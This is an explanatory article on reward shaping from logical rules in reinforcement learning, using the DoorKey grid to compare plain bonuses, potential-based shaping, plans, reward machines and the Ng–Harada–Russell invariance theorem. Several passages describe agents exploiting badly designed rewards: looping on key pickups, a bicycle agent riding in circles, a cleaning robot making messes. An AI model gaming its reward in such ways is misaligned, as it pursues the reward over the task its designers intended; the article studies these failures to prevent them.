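# Reward shaping from logical rules in reinforcement learning: when it slows learning and when wrong rules mislead

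## Reinforcement learning, sparse rewards and logical rules

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds rewards for useful intermediate steps to those the task itself provides. Designers often already have their knowledge in the form of a rule, such as "fetch the matching key before the door", which they can naturally turn into an extra reward. Rules can be incomplete or wrong, however, and extra reward is only one way to use them. Researchers disagree about how well it works. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) describes methods that work through the reward as highly sensitive to badly specified rules, but it also cites experiments in which shaping helped even though the plans behind it were incomplete or partly incorrect.

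### Agents, returns and Q-values

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to success or timeout.

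The agent's objective is a large return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. Murari and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 20 steps away is multiplied by about 0.82, and one 200 steps away by about 0.13.

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from a particular action in a particular state:

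Q(s, a) ≈ the average of G when the agent takes a in s and follows its policy afterwards

These estimates start out wrong. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects them after each step by moving Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. The effect of a reward therefore spreads back from where the agent found it to earlier steps, roughly one step per correction. The deep Q-network (DQN) keeps its Q-values in a neural network. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the other algorithm relevant here, trains a network that outputs the policy directly, and makes an action more likely when it led to more return than expected.

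An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether its low estimates were mistaken. Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest remedy:

with probability ε, take a random action; with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest Q(s, a)

Designers usually set ε high at the start and lower it during training, as Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) explain in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*. PPO doesn't need ε because it samples actions from the policy, so it sometimes takes unlikely ones.

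### The DoorKey grid

Much of the work on rules uses DoorKey, a small puzzle from MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds that Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues documented in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023). The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door of the same colour, and walk to a green goal square. It sees only a patch of 7 × 7 cells in front of it, with three numbers encoding each cell's object, colour and state. It has five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The library defines seven actions, but the Farama Foundation's page *Door Key* marks "drop" and "done" as unused. The standard version has one key. Harder variants scatter two or four keys of different colours, so the agent must also choose between them.

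Nothing the agent does along the way earns any reward. Reward comes only at the goal:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

The maximum number of steps is ten times the number of cells, or 640 for an 8 × 8 grid and 2,560 for a 16 × 16 grid. On the smaller grid, an agent receives a reward of about 0.97 if it reaches the goal in 20 steps, about 0.16 if it takes 600 steps, and zero if it doesn't reach the goal within the limit.

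### Why a sparse reward is hard, and how hard

A reward is sparse when it is zero until the agent completes the task. Before the agent's first success, the updates to its Q-values contain no information about which action is better, so it has to reach the goal by chance.

An agent that chooses actions at random can seem to have almost no chance of finding a solution. If a solution takes 20 actions and there are five to choose from at each step, there are 5²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁴, and the agent has about one chance in 10¹⁴ of producing any particular one. Murari and colleagues gave their agents 5 million steps on the 8 × 8 grid with one key, enough for 250,000 sequences of 20 actions. The chance of producing a particular sequence in that many attempts is roughly 1 in 400 million.

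Yet plain PPO, without any rules, learned that task quickly in their experiments. The calculation overstates the difficulty because many action sequences succeed. Turning left and then right again only wastes two steps, toggling an empty cell does no harm, and the episode lasts 640 steps, not 20. Different sequences also often lead to the same state. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) counts only about 9,240 distinct states in one fixed 8 × 8 layout.

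In the same paper, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is some deterministic task on which it must try about half of all Aᵀ action sequences, where A is the number of actions and T the length of the episode. Only one sequence in that task earns a reward. To compare this worst case with practice, they tabulated 155 tasks from popular benchmarks, including DoorKey, and computed Q-values for a policy that acts at random. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would behave optimally. There, random play reached reward noticeably more often after a good first move than after a bad one. Their "effective horizon" measures roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before it can use random play to evaluate what follows. They prove that the amount of experience required to learn a task need grow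 exponentially only with that number, not with the full length of the task. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to environments with an element of chance.

The difficulty also depends on what counts as one action. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, gave their DoorKey agent high-level actions: go to an object, fetch a key, open a door. With these actions, a network with random weights earned an average reward of 0.10, meaning it reached the goal in about one episode in ten. Success by luck is much rarer when each action is a single turn or step, and rarer still on larger grids. DoorKey has 265 states on a 5 × 5 grid and about 358,000 on a 16 × 16 grid. Advice about where to look ought to help most on the larger grids and when there are several keys.

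### Predicates, grounding and the three DoorKey rules

Logical advice is written with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the current state, such as locked(d) for "door d is locked". Capital letters like X and Y are variables, which can stand for any object. Grounding is the procedure that decides from raw observations which predicates are true. This is easy in DoorKey because the cell codes include each door's state, and locked(d) is true when door d has state code 2. Veronese and colleagues assume that the designer supplies this procedure in advance, though they do not require the list of predicates to be complete. If the observations were camera images instead of cell codes, grounding would itself be a source of error.

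An if-then rule has a head and a body, with an arrow between them. The commas in the body mean "and", and when the whole body is true, the rule recommends the action in the head. Hazra and De Raedt obtained three such rules for DoorKey. Murari and colleagues write them as follows:

1. pickup(X) ← key(X), sameColor(X, Y), door(Y), notCarrying. If X is a key of the same colour as a door Y, and the agent is carrying nothing, pick up X.
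2. toggle(X) ← door(X), locked(X), carryingKey(Z), sameColor(X, Z). If X is a locked door and the agent carries a key Z of the same colour, open X.
3. goto(X) ← goal(X), unlocked. If X is the goal and the door is unlocked, go to X.

In a grid with a red key, a blue key and a locked red door, the agent starts out carrying nothing. The body of the pickup rule is true when X is the red key and Y is the door, but not when X is the blue key, because its colour doesn't match the door's. The recommended action is therefore to pick up the red key. Once the agent holds it, notCarrying becomes false and carryingKey becomes true, and the toggle rule applies to the door. When the door is open, the goto rule applies.

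None of the rules covers walking to the key or to the door, so their usefulness depends heavily on how the predicates are grounded. If key(X) becomes true as soon as a key comes into view, the pickup rule recommends picking it up even from across the room, where the action has no effect. If key(X) is true only when the agent faces the key, the recommendation is correct but rare. The goto rule recommends "go to the goal", which is not one of the five actions. Murari and colleagues treat it as a general direction for navigation.

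Hazra and De Raedt trained a neural network to produce these rules from experience rather than writing them by hand. On the kind of grid used in training, the rules earned an average reward of 0.80, against 0.90 for an ordinary neural network. With extra keys and doors, the rules still earned 0.78, while the ordinary network fell to 0.20. Rules from small tasks are useful in practice because they can carry over to larger tasks where learning from scratch is slow.

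Checking the rules at every step takes computing time, which grows with the number of ways to substitute objects for variables. For rule sets this small, Veronese and colleagues measured an increase in training time of only about 1 to 5 percent.

### Where a rule can enter learning

The same three rules can act on an agent at five points. The designer can add a shaping reward, written F, for following the rules or for making the progress they describe. An exploration bias makes the agent more likely to try recommended actions, without changing the reward. Value rescaling adjusts the Q-values in favour of recommended actions when the agent chooses an action. An extra term in the policy loss, the quantity that training minimises, favours policies that are consistent with the rules. An action mask removes the actions that the rules exclude from the permitted set.

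How much harm a bad rule can do depends on where it enters the learning process. If a mask removes the correct action, the agent cannot discover the mistake, whereas a mild exploration bias only makes the agent try the correct action less often. With shaping, the effect depends on how the designer constructs the extra reward.

### Measuring sample efficiency

A method that learns faster than another is more sample-efficient, meaning that an agent needs fewer steps of interaction to reach a given performance. Researchers measure sample efficiency in several ways, and the choice of measure can change how methods rank.

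One way to measure learning speed is to count the steps an algorithm takes to reach a performance threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold at optimal behaviour. They use the smallest number of steps after which the algorithm has at least an even chance of having found an optimal policy, and estimate it as the median over several runs. The measure is easy to interpret, but it is undefined for a run that never reaches the threshold.

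The area under the learning curve (AUC) avoids that problem. It adds up performance over all of training, so every run gets a score, and early learning raises that score. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used it to test whether an agent trained in one environment learned faster in another. However, AUC mixes learning speed with final performance. An agent that immediately reaches a return of 0.6 and stays there has the same AUC as an agent that gets a return of 0 for the first third of training and 0.9 from then on.

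The solve rate is the fraction of training runs that end with the task solved. Each run uses a different random seed, a number that determines chance events such as the initial network weights and the exploratory actions. When rewards are sparse, the solve rate is often the most informative measure, because a run tends either to find the goal and improve or to stay at zero reward. It does not measure how quickly a run learns.

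A fair comparison counts only the task's own reward, whatever measure is used, because an agent that earns shaping rewards would otherwise score higher just for receiving them. For this reason, Veronese and colleagues and Murari and colleagues both leave shaping rewards out of their learning curves.

The risk of a false conclusion also depends on the number of seeds, a relationship that Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) worked out in *How Many Random Seeds?*. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, still found that common practice yields weak statistical evidence. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and soft actor-critic on 59 control tasks with 100 seeds each, which revealed variation that small samples miss. Only about 32 percent of the resulting distributions were compatible with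 a bell curve. Others were lopsided or had two peaks, one for runs that worked and one for runs that did not. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 percent of the PPO runs failed.

Published learning curves can hide such a split. Many show the average with a shaded band for the standard error. This band measures uncertainty about the average, so it narrows as runs are added, even when the runs differ widely. In the pendulum task, even the wider band of one standard deviation did not cover the cluster of failed runs.

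Both Laidlaw and colleagues and Veronese and colleagues used five seeds. If an algorithm fails in 30 percent of its runs, an experiment with five seeds has about a one in six chance of showing no failures, and about the same chance of showing three or more. One laboratory could therefore report that the algorithm always works while another, testing it on the same task, reports that it usually fails.

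## How a rule is turned into extra reward

Shaping leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, except that it uses r + F wherever it used the task's reward r. The designer only has to compute the extra reward F from the rules at every step.

### The plain bonus

The simplest shaping reward is a fixed sum for obeying a rule:

F = b if the agent satisfies a rule on this step, and 0 otherwise

In DoorKey, the designer might set b = 0.1 for holding the key that matches the door. The agent then gets feedback on its actions long before it first reaches the goal.

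However, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly. With γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and then stands still until the 640-step limit earns a return of almost 10. Reaching the goal earns less than 1, so the best behaviour under the new reward is never to open the door. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) cites a similar case, in which an office robot rewarded for each piece of trash it picks up may learn to make a mess and then clean it up.

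Rewarding the agent for picking up the key instead of for holding it removes this loophole in DoorKey, because the agent has no action for putting the key down. In other tasks, the designer has to keep a record of which steps the agent has already completed. One of the comparison methods in *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) used an automaton for this. The agent received +5 for each subgoal it completed in the right order, −1 for attempting one out of order, −0.1 for every step, and +10 for finishing. In a simple sequence, the agent can earn each +5 only once per episode. The designer still has to guess the sizes of the rewards. Here, two subgoals were worth as much as finishing the task, and a designer can't work out from a rule such as "fetch the key before the door" whether that is too much.

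### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a different form in 1999. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, which is higher the further the agent has got by the standard of the rules, and pays for the change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. A shaping reward of this form provably leaves the best policy unchanged if the designer handles the end of an episode correctly.

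For DoorKey, let Φ be 0 before the agent has the key, 1 once it carries the key, and 2 once the door is open. With γ = 0.99:

- taking the key earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99
- waiting with the key earns 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01
- opening the door earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98

"Waiting" covers every action that leaves the potential unchanged, including a useful step towards the door. Walking ten steps with the key therefore reduces the total reward by 0.10 before discounting. Standing still with the key earned a lot of reward under the plain bonus, but now loses a little on every step.

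If the agent could drop the key, it would receive an extra reward of 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 for doing so. If it dropped the key one step after picking it up, that −1 would be discounted to −0.99 at the time of the pickup and exactly cancel the 0.99 it gained, so repeatedly picking up and dropping the key would earn no extra reward overall.

The formula leaves the choice of values for Φ to the designer. Researchers have derived them from plans, automata, and measures of how close a logical formula is to being satisfied.

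### Potentials from a plan

An if-then rule recommends an action without stating what the action will bring about, so a program can't chain such rules into a plan. STRIPS, a classic notation for automated planning, adds the missing part. A STRIPS operator lists an action's preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. DoorKey needs three operators:

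- take the key: the agent must carry nothing and the key must match the door; afterwards the agent carries the key
- open the door: the agent must carry the matching key and the door must be locked; afterwards the door is unlocked
- go to the goal: the door must be unlocked; afterwards the agent is at the goal

A planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the starting facts to the goal facts. In this example, it finds the sequence key, door, goal.

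Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, turned such plans into potentials. Their method translates each detailed state into an abstract one, such as "carries the key, door locked", and sets Φ to the step at which that abstract state appears in the plan. In DoorKey this yields the values 0, 1 and 2 used above. They tested the method in a maze of 13 × 18 cells with seven rooms and halls. The agent had to collect six flags and bring them to a goal, where its reward was proportional to the number of flags. Their planner produced a 16-step plan.

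Most abstract states never occur in the plan, and they need potentials too. Setting these potentials to zero can leave the agent stuck when the plan is wrong. Suppose the agent has reached step 6 and the doorway it needs for step 7 doesn't exist. Every other exit leads to a state outside the plan. With γ = 0.99, taking one of those exits gives an extra reward of 0.99 × 0 − 6 = −6, while staying put gives 0.99 × 6 − 6 = −0.06 each time. Over an endless episode the totals are equal, because the small penalties add up to 6 after discounting. But the agent receives the large penalty immediately and the small ones one at a time, so it will take a long time to learn that leaving was no worse.

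Grzes and Kudenko instead gave a state outside the plan the potential of the last plan state the agent had visited. The penalty for leaving at step 6 is then 0.06, the same as for staying, so the agent can look for another route. Because the agent can enter the same outside state from different steps of the plan, they stored the highest potential each outside state had received so far, which kept the potential from repeatedly rising and falling. This method removes the extra penalty for leaving a bad plan but doesn't give the agent a better plan, and their tests with faulty plans had mixed results.

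With a correct plan, the gain was large. The experiments used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate from the action the agent takes next. Without shaping, the agent didn't learn to bring more than one flag in any of ten runs. It picked up the flag nearest the direct route and went straight to the goal. Setting Φ to the number of flags collected didn't solve the problem either, since that potential favours whichever flag is closest. The agent learned to bring all six flags only when the potential included the plan, and even then not in every run.

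Grzes and Kudenko's most informative comparison was with a potential that used the same knowledge differently. They listed all 448 abstract states and calculated a value for each, so that the potential rose along every route towards the goal instead of along a single plan. They scaled it so that neighbouring states differed by one, as in the plan. With SARSA, this potential did worse than simply counting flags, so a potential with more information can be a worse guide. They attribute the poor result to the agent spreading its experience over many promising routes and settling on the short one before it had learned any of the long ones properly. In the first 50 episodes of one run, the agent entered 202 abstract states, against 106 with the plan, but a count from a single run supports that explanation only weakly.

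### From a temporal formula to a reward machine

A plan fixes one order of events. Many tasks allow several, and temporal logic can express them. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", which refer to a sequence of states instead of a single one. The DoorKey task becomes:

eventually (key and eventually (door and eventually goal))

A standard procedure translates a formula of this kind into a finite automaton, whose states record what the agent still has to do. The DoorKey automaton has four states:

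- u₀: key, door and goal remain
- u₁: door and goal remain
- u₂: only the goal remains
- u₃: the formula is satisfied (the accepting state)

The automaton starts in u₀. At each step it receives the predicates that are currently true and either moves to another state or stays in the same one. When the grounding procedure detects that the agent has picked up the key, the automaton moves to u₁.

Adding a reward to each transition produces a reward machine. In DoorKey, the transition from u₂ to u₃ might output 1 and all others 0. The definition in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also includes a rejecting state, for a task the agent has irrecoverably failed. The agent learns from the environment state and the machine state together, because a reward for "door after key" depends on the past, whereas standard algorithms assume that reward depends only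 on the current state and action. The machine state supplies the relevant history. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it can also serve as memory. A DoorKey agent sees only a small patch of the grid, but the machine state still records that the door is open after the agent turns away.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, describe the general construction. The designer writes a list of formulas, each with its own reward. A program translates every formula into an automaton, runs the automata side by side, and outputs the sum of the rewards whose formulas the agent's history now satisfies. One of their examples is a crafting game in which the agent makes a bridge by collecting wood and iron in any order and then using a factory. The formula is:

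eventually (wood and eventually factory) and eventually (iron and eventually factory)

The automaton has one branch that puts wood first and another that puts iron first, while a single plan would have to choose one order and treat the other as a departure. However, the automaton can become large. Three automata with four states each can combine into one with 64 states, and in the worst case the automaton for one formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools still work well in practice. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani likewise built a language and a compiler for robot tasks in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), because users otherwise often have to shape the reward by hand.

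Once the machine exists, the potential Φ can be defined on its states. One option is to base Φ on the distance to acceptance, which is the smallest number of transitions that lead to an accepting state. Alinejad and colleagues used a potential of this type in another of their comparison methods. Φ must be higher when the distance is shorter, so it is set to minus the distance, giving −3, −2 and −1 for the first three DoorKey states.

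### Value iteration and the choice of numbers

The other option is to calculate what each machine state is worth. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, treat the machine as a small task of its own, in which the agent can trigger any transition in a single step. Value iteration then solves that task. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

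v(u) ← the highest value of (reward + γ · v(next state)) over all transitions from u

For DoorKey with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, v(u₂) becomes 1, v(u₁) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and v(u₀) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With Φ = v, the shaping rewards are:

- taking the key earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0
- waiting at the start earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081
- opening the door earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
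- waiting with the key earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09

The extra reward is zero along the best path because value iteration makes each value exactly γ times the next one, and the shaping formula subtracts each value from γ times the next. The agent therefore receives no positive reward for taking the key. It only avoids the penalty for waiting on that one step, and each step toward the door then carries a slightly larger penalty than the steps before it took the key.

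The table compares the possible choices. The last column is the immediate advantage of taking the key over waiting at the start.

| Potential for u₀, u₁, u₂ | γ | Taking the key | Waiting at the start | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan step: 0, 1, 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Minus distance: −3, −2, −1 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Value iteration: 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.081 | 0.081 |
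| Value iteration: 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Negated values: −0.81, −0.9, −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 |

The advantage equals γ times the difference between the two potentials, so it grows with the gap between neighbouring potentials. Potentials based on plan steps and on distances differ by a constant of 3, which changes the reward for waiting from zero to 0.03 but leaves the advantage at 0.99. Value iteration puts the potentials much closer together because it assumes that each stage takes one step, whereas fetching the key in the grid may take ten or twenty. The gaps shrink as γ approaches 1. At the common setting of 0.99, the values are correct for the machine but differ too little to give the agent much guidance in the grid. A designer can strengthen the signal by multiplying the potentials by a constant, but this also raises the penalty for waiting, which is (1 −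 γ)Φ per step when Φ is positive.

The last row of the table is the published method. Camacho and colleagues and Toro Icarte and colleagues both set Φ to minus the value. In their main example, an agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office. At γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.09 for each step it waits before it has the coffee and 0.10 for each step it waits afterwards. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this as an incentive to fetch the coffee. But the step that fetches the coffee earns nothing, so the agent misses the 0.09 it would have earned by waiting. With discounting, the incentive disappears, because waiting forever without coffee and fetching it at once then waiting forever both total 0.9. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the positive sign instead, after finding in its experiments that this also works and makes the rewards easier to interpret.

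The negated version still helped in small grid worlds. In 60 trials in the office world, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping improved Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action. They had started every Q-value at 2, more than the agent can ever earn by waiting, so untried actions still looked attractive. In a world of moving coloured balls, where they used deep networks, shaping lowered the performance of every method they trained on several tasks at once. Camacho and colleagues had earlier found no benefit in a version of the same world and called the result counter-intuitive. Neither paper establishes the cause.

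### Scoring how nearly a formula holds

Potentials over an automaton change only when the agent completes a stage. During the walk to the key, the machine state stays the same and the agent gets no hint about direction. Quantitative semantics address this by replacing true and false with a number. Li and colleagues use a score that is positive when the agent's trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it:

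- "x is less than c" scores c − x
- "A and B" scores the lower of the two scores
- "A or B" scores the higher of the two
- "always A" scores the lowest value of A over time
- "eventually A" scores the highest value of A over time

For the formula "eventually x is less than 10", consider a trajectory in which x is first 11 and then 5. The two states score −1 and 5, so the trajectory scores 5. A trajectory that only got down to 12 would score −2, and one that only got down to 11 would score −1, so the scores distinguish the two failures by how close each came to satisfying the formula.

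The score applies to a whole trajectory, so Li and colleagues could give it as a reward only at the end of an episode. From this reward, the agent can learn how good the attempt was but not which action made the difference. Under the rule for "and", improving one condition also doesn't raise the score while another condition has a lower one. In simulated tasks with a three-jointed robot arm, their agents learned faster and reached better policies than agents with hand-written rewards. However, they measured quality by the same score they had used as the reward, which favours their method.

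*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a monitor that produces a score at every step. The monitor stores running minimums and maximums so that it can update the formula's value, a number between 0 and 1, as each new state arrives. The grounding procedure therefore has to supply degrees of truth instead of true or false. The paper compares this monitor with Boolean ones, which give reward only when the agent has satisfied the formula. The graded monitor did at least as well in every environment and better in some.

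Their monitor outputs the score as the reward, so it can have the same weakness as the plain bonus. For an "eventually" formula, an agent that has scored 0.8 continues to receive 0.8 on each later step. If success ends the episode, staying near the goal may earn more than reaching it. Using the score as a potential would avoid this, since the agent would earn a reward only for raising it. A poor measure of distance is a problem with both methods. In DoorKey, straight-line distance to the goal would draw the agent to the wall between the two rooms when it should be looking for the key.

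Alinejad and colleagues avoid choosing reward sizes for the subgoals. They score each trajectory by the number of subgoals completed, minus a small amount for the distance to the next one, and train a reward model to match how these scores rank pairs of trajectories. The exact scores don't matter as long as they put trajectories in the right order. But the learned reward replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, so ranking errors change the goal the agent is trained to pursue.

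### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no final state to approach. A robot may have to patrol between points A and B for as long as it runs, with a reward of 1 each time it returns to A. Its reward machine is a loop of two states, "heading for B" and "heading for A". A potential that counts steps has to come back down when the loop closes. With potentials of 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 when the robot reaches B and subtracts 1 when it returns to A. The subtraction cancels the task's own reward, so shaping moves the reward from the end of each lap to the halfway point.

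Rules of the form "always A" pose a different problem because they describe a condition to maintain rather than a task to complete. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for them. In its example, a cleaning robot is advised to "always keep a human in view" because trash tends to appear near people. The method first finds the safe set, which contains every combination of state and action from which the robot has no chance of breaking the rule later. The robot may already be outside this set if the person it sees is about to step into a side room. Combinations in the set receive a potential of 1, and all others receive minus the distance to the nearest safe state.

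Jiang and colleagues also drop the discount factor, which can make an agent in an endless task sacrifice long-term benefit for short-term gain. Their agent maximises its average reward per step, and the shaping reward becomes:

F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

where a* is the best action in the next state according to the task's own reward. The agent doesn't know a* in advance and uses its current estimate.

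Because this potential depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to the learned Q-values before choosing an action. Shaping lowers each learned Q-value by Φ(s, a). Suppose two actions have true Q-values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 1 and −2. The agent learns 4 and 6, and would pick the worse action. Adding the potentials back restores 5 and 4. A potential that depends only on the state doesn't need this correction, because it shifts the Q-values of all actions in that state by the same amount. With the correction, the robot can still break the rule when that earns more reward, for instance when trash has piled up in an empty room.

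### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise Φ during training, perhaps because the agent has discovered that a step in the plan is impossible. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes such revisions from changes in potential that only reflect a change of state. When a DoorKey agent picks up the key, its potential goes from 0 to 1, but Φ itself is unchanged because each machine state keeps the same potential. The classical guarantee assumes that Φ is fixed in this sense. Grzes and Kudenko's rule for states outside the plan doesn't quite meet that condition, because the stored maximum for such a state can rise during training.

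Devlin and Kudenko extended the theory in 2012 to potentials that vary with time. Their formula uses each potential as it stood when the agent was in the state concerned:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent was in s and s′. If the designer raises the potential for carrying the key from 1 to 1.5 while the agent is standing still with it, the agent earns 0.99 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.485 for doing nothing. This reward is needed because the next step will subtract the new potential of 1.5, which must first have been added. Using the new value in both terms would later subtract potential that the agent had never received.

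A DQN stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly, so after a designer revises Φ, its replay memory can contain shaping rewards from several versions of Φ. Bahrpeyma lists replay memories and the rescaling of rewards during training among the features of modern systems that can affect the guarantee. Researchers don't yet know how quickly a designer can revise a potential without destabilising the learner.

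## When added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

A plain bonus can make a loop more attractive than the task. In DoorKey the agent can't put the key down, but suppose it could, and suppose the designer pays 0.5 for each pickup. The agent can then pick up the key, drop it, and pick it up again on every second step. At γ = 0.99, in an episode of unlimited length, this is worth:

0.5 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25

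Finishing the task is worth at most 1. A 640-step limit barely changes how this compares with looping, because discounting makes the later pickups almost worthless. Reducing the bonus is an unreliable fix, because it would have to be below about 0.02 before finishing gave more reward than looping, and lower still on larger grids, where the goal is further away.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

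A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the bicycle problem with simple arithmetic. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every step in the right direction also gets a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then gives a total of 1, so enough round trips give more reward than reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back gives −4 and a round trip gives a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

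### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that don't come from a potential. Their theorem covers any task with a discount factor γ below 1 and any bounded potential Φ. If the shaping reward is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a policy is optimal for the reward r + F exactly when it is optimal for r alone.

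To see why, follow an episode through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each shaping reward back to the start:

- from s₀ to s₁: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- from s₁ to s₂: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- from s₂ to s₃: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 when the episode ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) disappears. In an episode that never ends, the term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

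If two policies have average returns of 0.8 and 0.5 from a start with potential 1, their shaped returns are −0.2 and −0.5, so the gap is still 0.3. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. As Klassen points out, a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

The original proof works with Q-values instead of whole episodes. The optimal Q-values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation:

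Q*(s, a) = average of r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ · max [Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

The first bracket is the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action remains the best.

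Both proofs hold even if the potential comes from a mistaken rule. Suppose a rule assigns a potential of 1 to carrying the blue key when the door is red. The agent earns 0.99 for picking up the key, but shaping subtracts the same discounted amount by the end of the episode.

### The pickup loop with a potential

With a potential, dropping the key cancels the reward for picking it up. If Φ is 0.5 while the agent carries the key and 0 otherwise, a pickup earns 0.495, but the cycle of picking up and dropping the key nets zero however often the agent repeats it. The plain bonus gave about 25 for repeating the same cycle.

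An agent that starts with the key loses 0.5 by dropping it and regains 0.99 × 0.495 ≈ 0.49 by picking it up again, so it loses about 0.01 per cycle. If it repeats the cycle forever, it loses 0.5 in total. It would also lose 0.5 through shaping if it went straight to the goal, because the potential at the start was 0.5. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. A single loop can earn or lose some, but no policy can gain an advantage over another by looping.

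### In what sense the potential form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only the potential form is guaranteed to be safe. Any other shaping reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in at least one task.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain intuitively why, without discounting, the shaping rewards must add up to zero around every loop. If a loop has a positive sum, there is a task in which circling forever beats finishing. If a loop has a negative sum, shaping can drive the agent away from a loop that the task rewards. If every loop sums to zero, the total along a path depends only on where it starts and ends, so that total can serve as the potential.

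Only potential-based bonuses are safe in every task, but a particular task may tolerate others. For example, in a fixed 8 × 8 DoorKey layout that needs 20 steps, with the usual rule that the agent can't drop the key, a plain bonus of 0.001 for picking up the key isn't potential-based. But finishing one step late reduces the discounted reward by about 0.009, nine times the bonus, so the agent can't gain by delaying. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment has some harmless shaping rewards that can't be written as potential differences. To use one, though, the designer has to know something about the task or estimate it during training.

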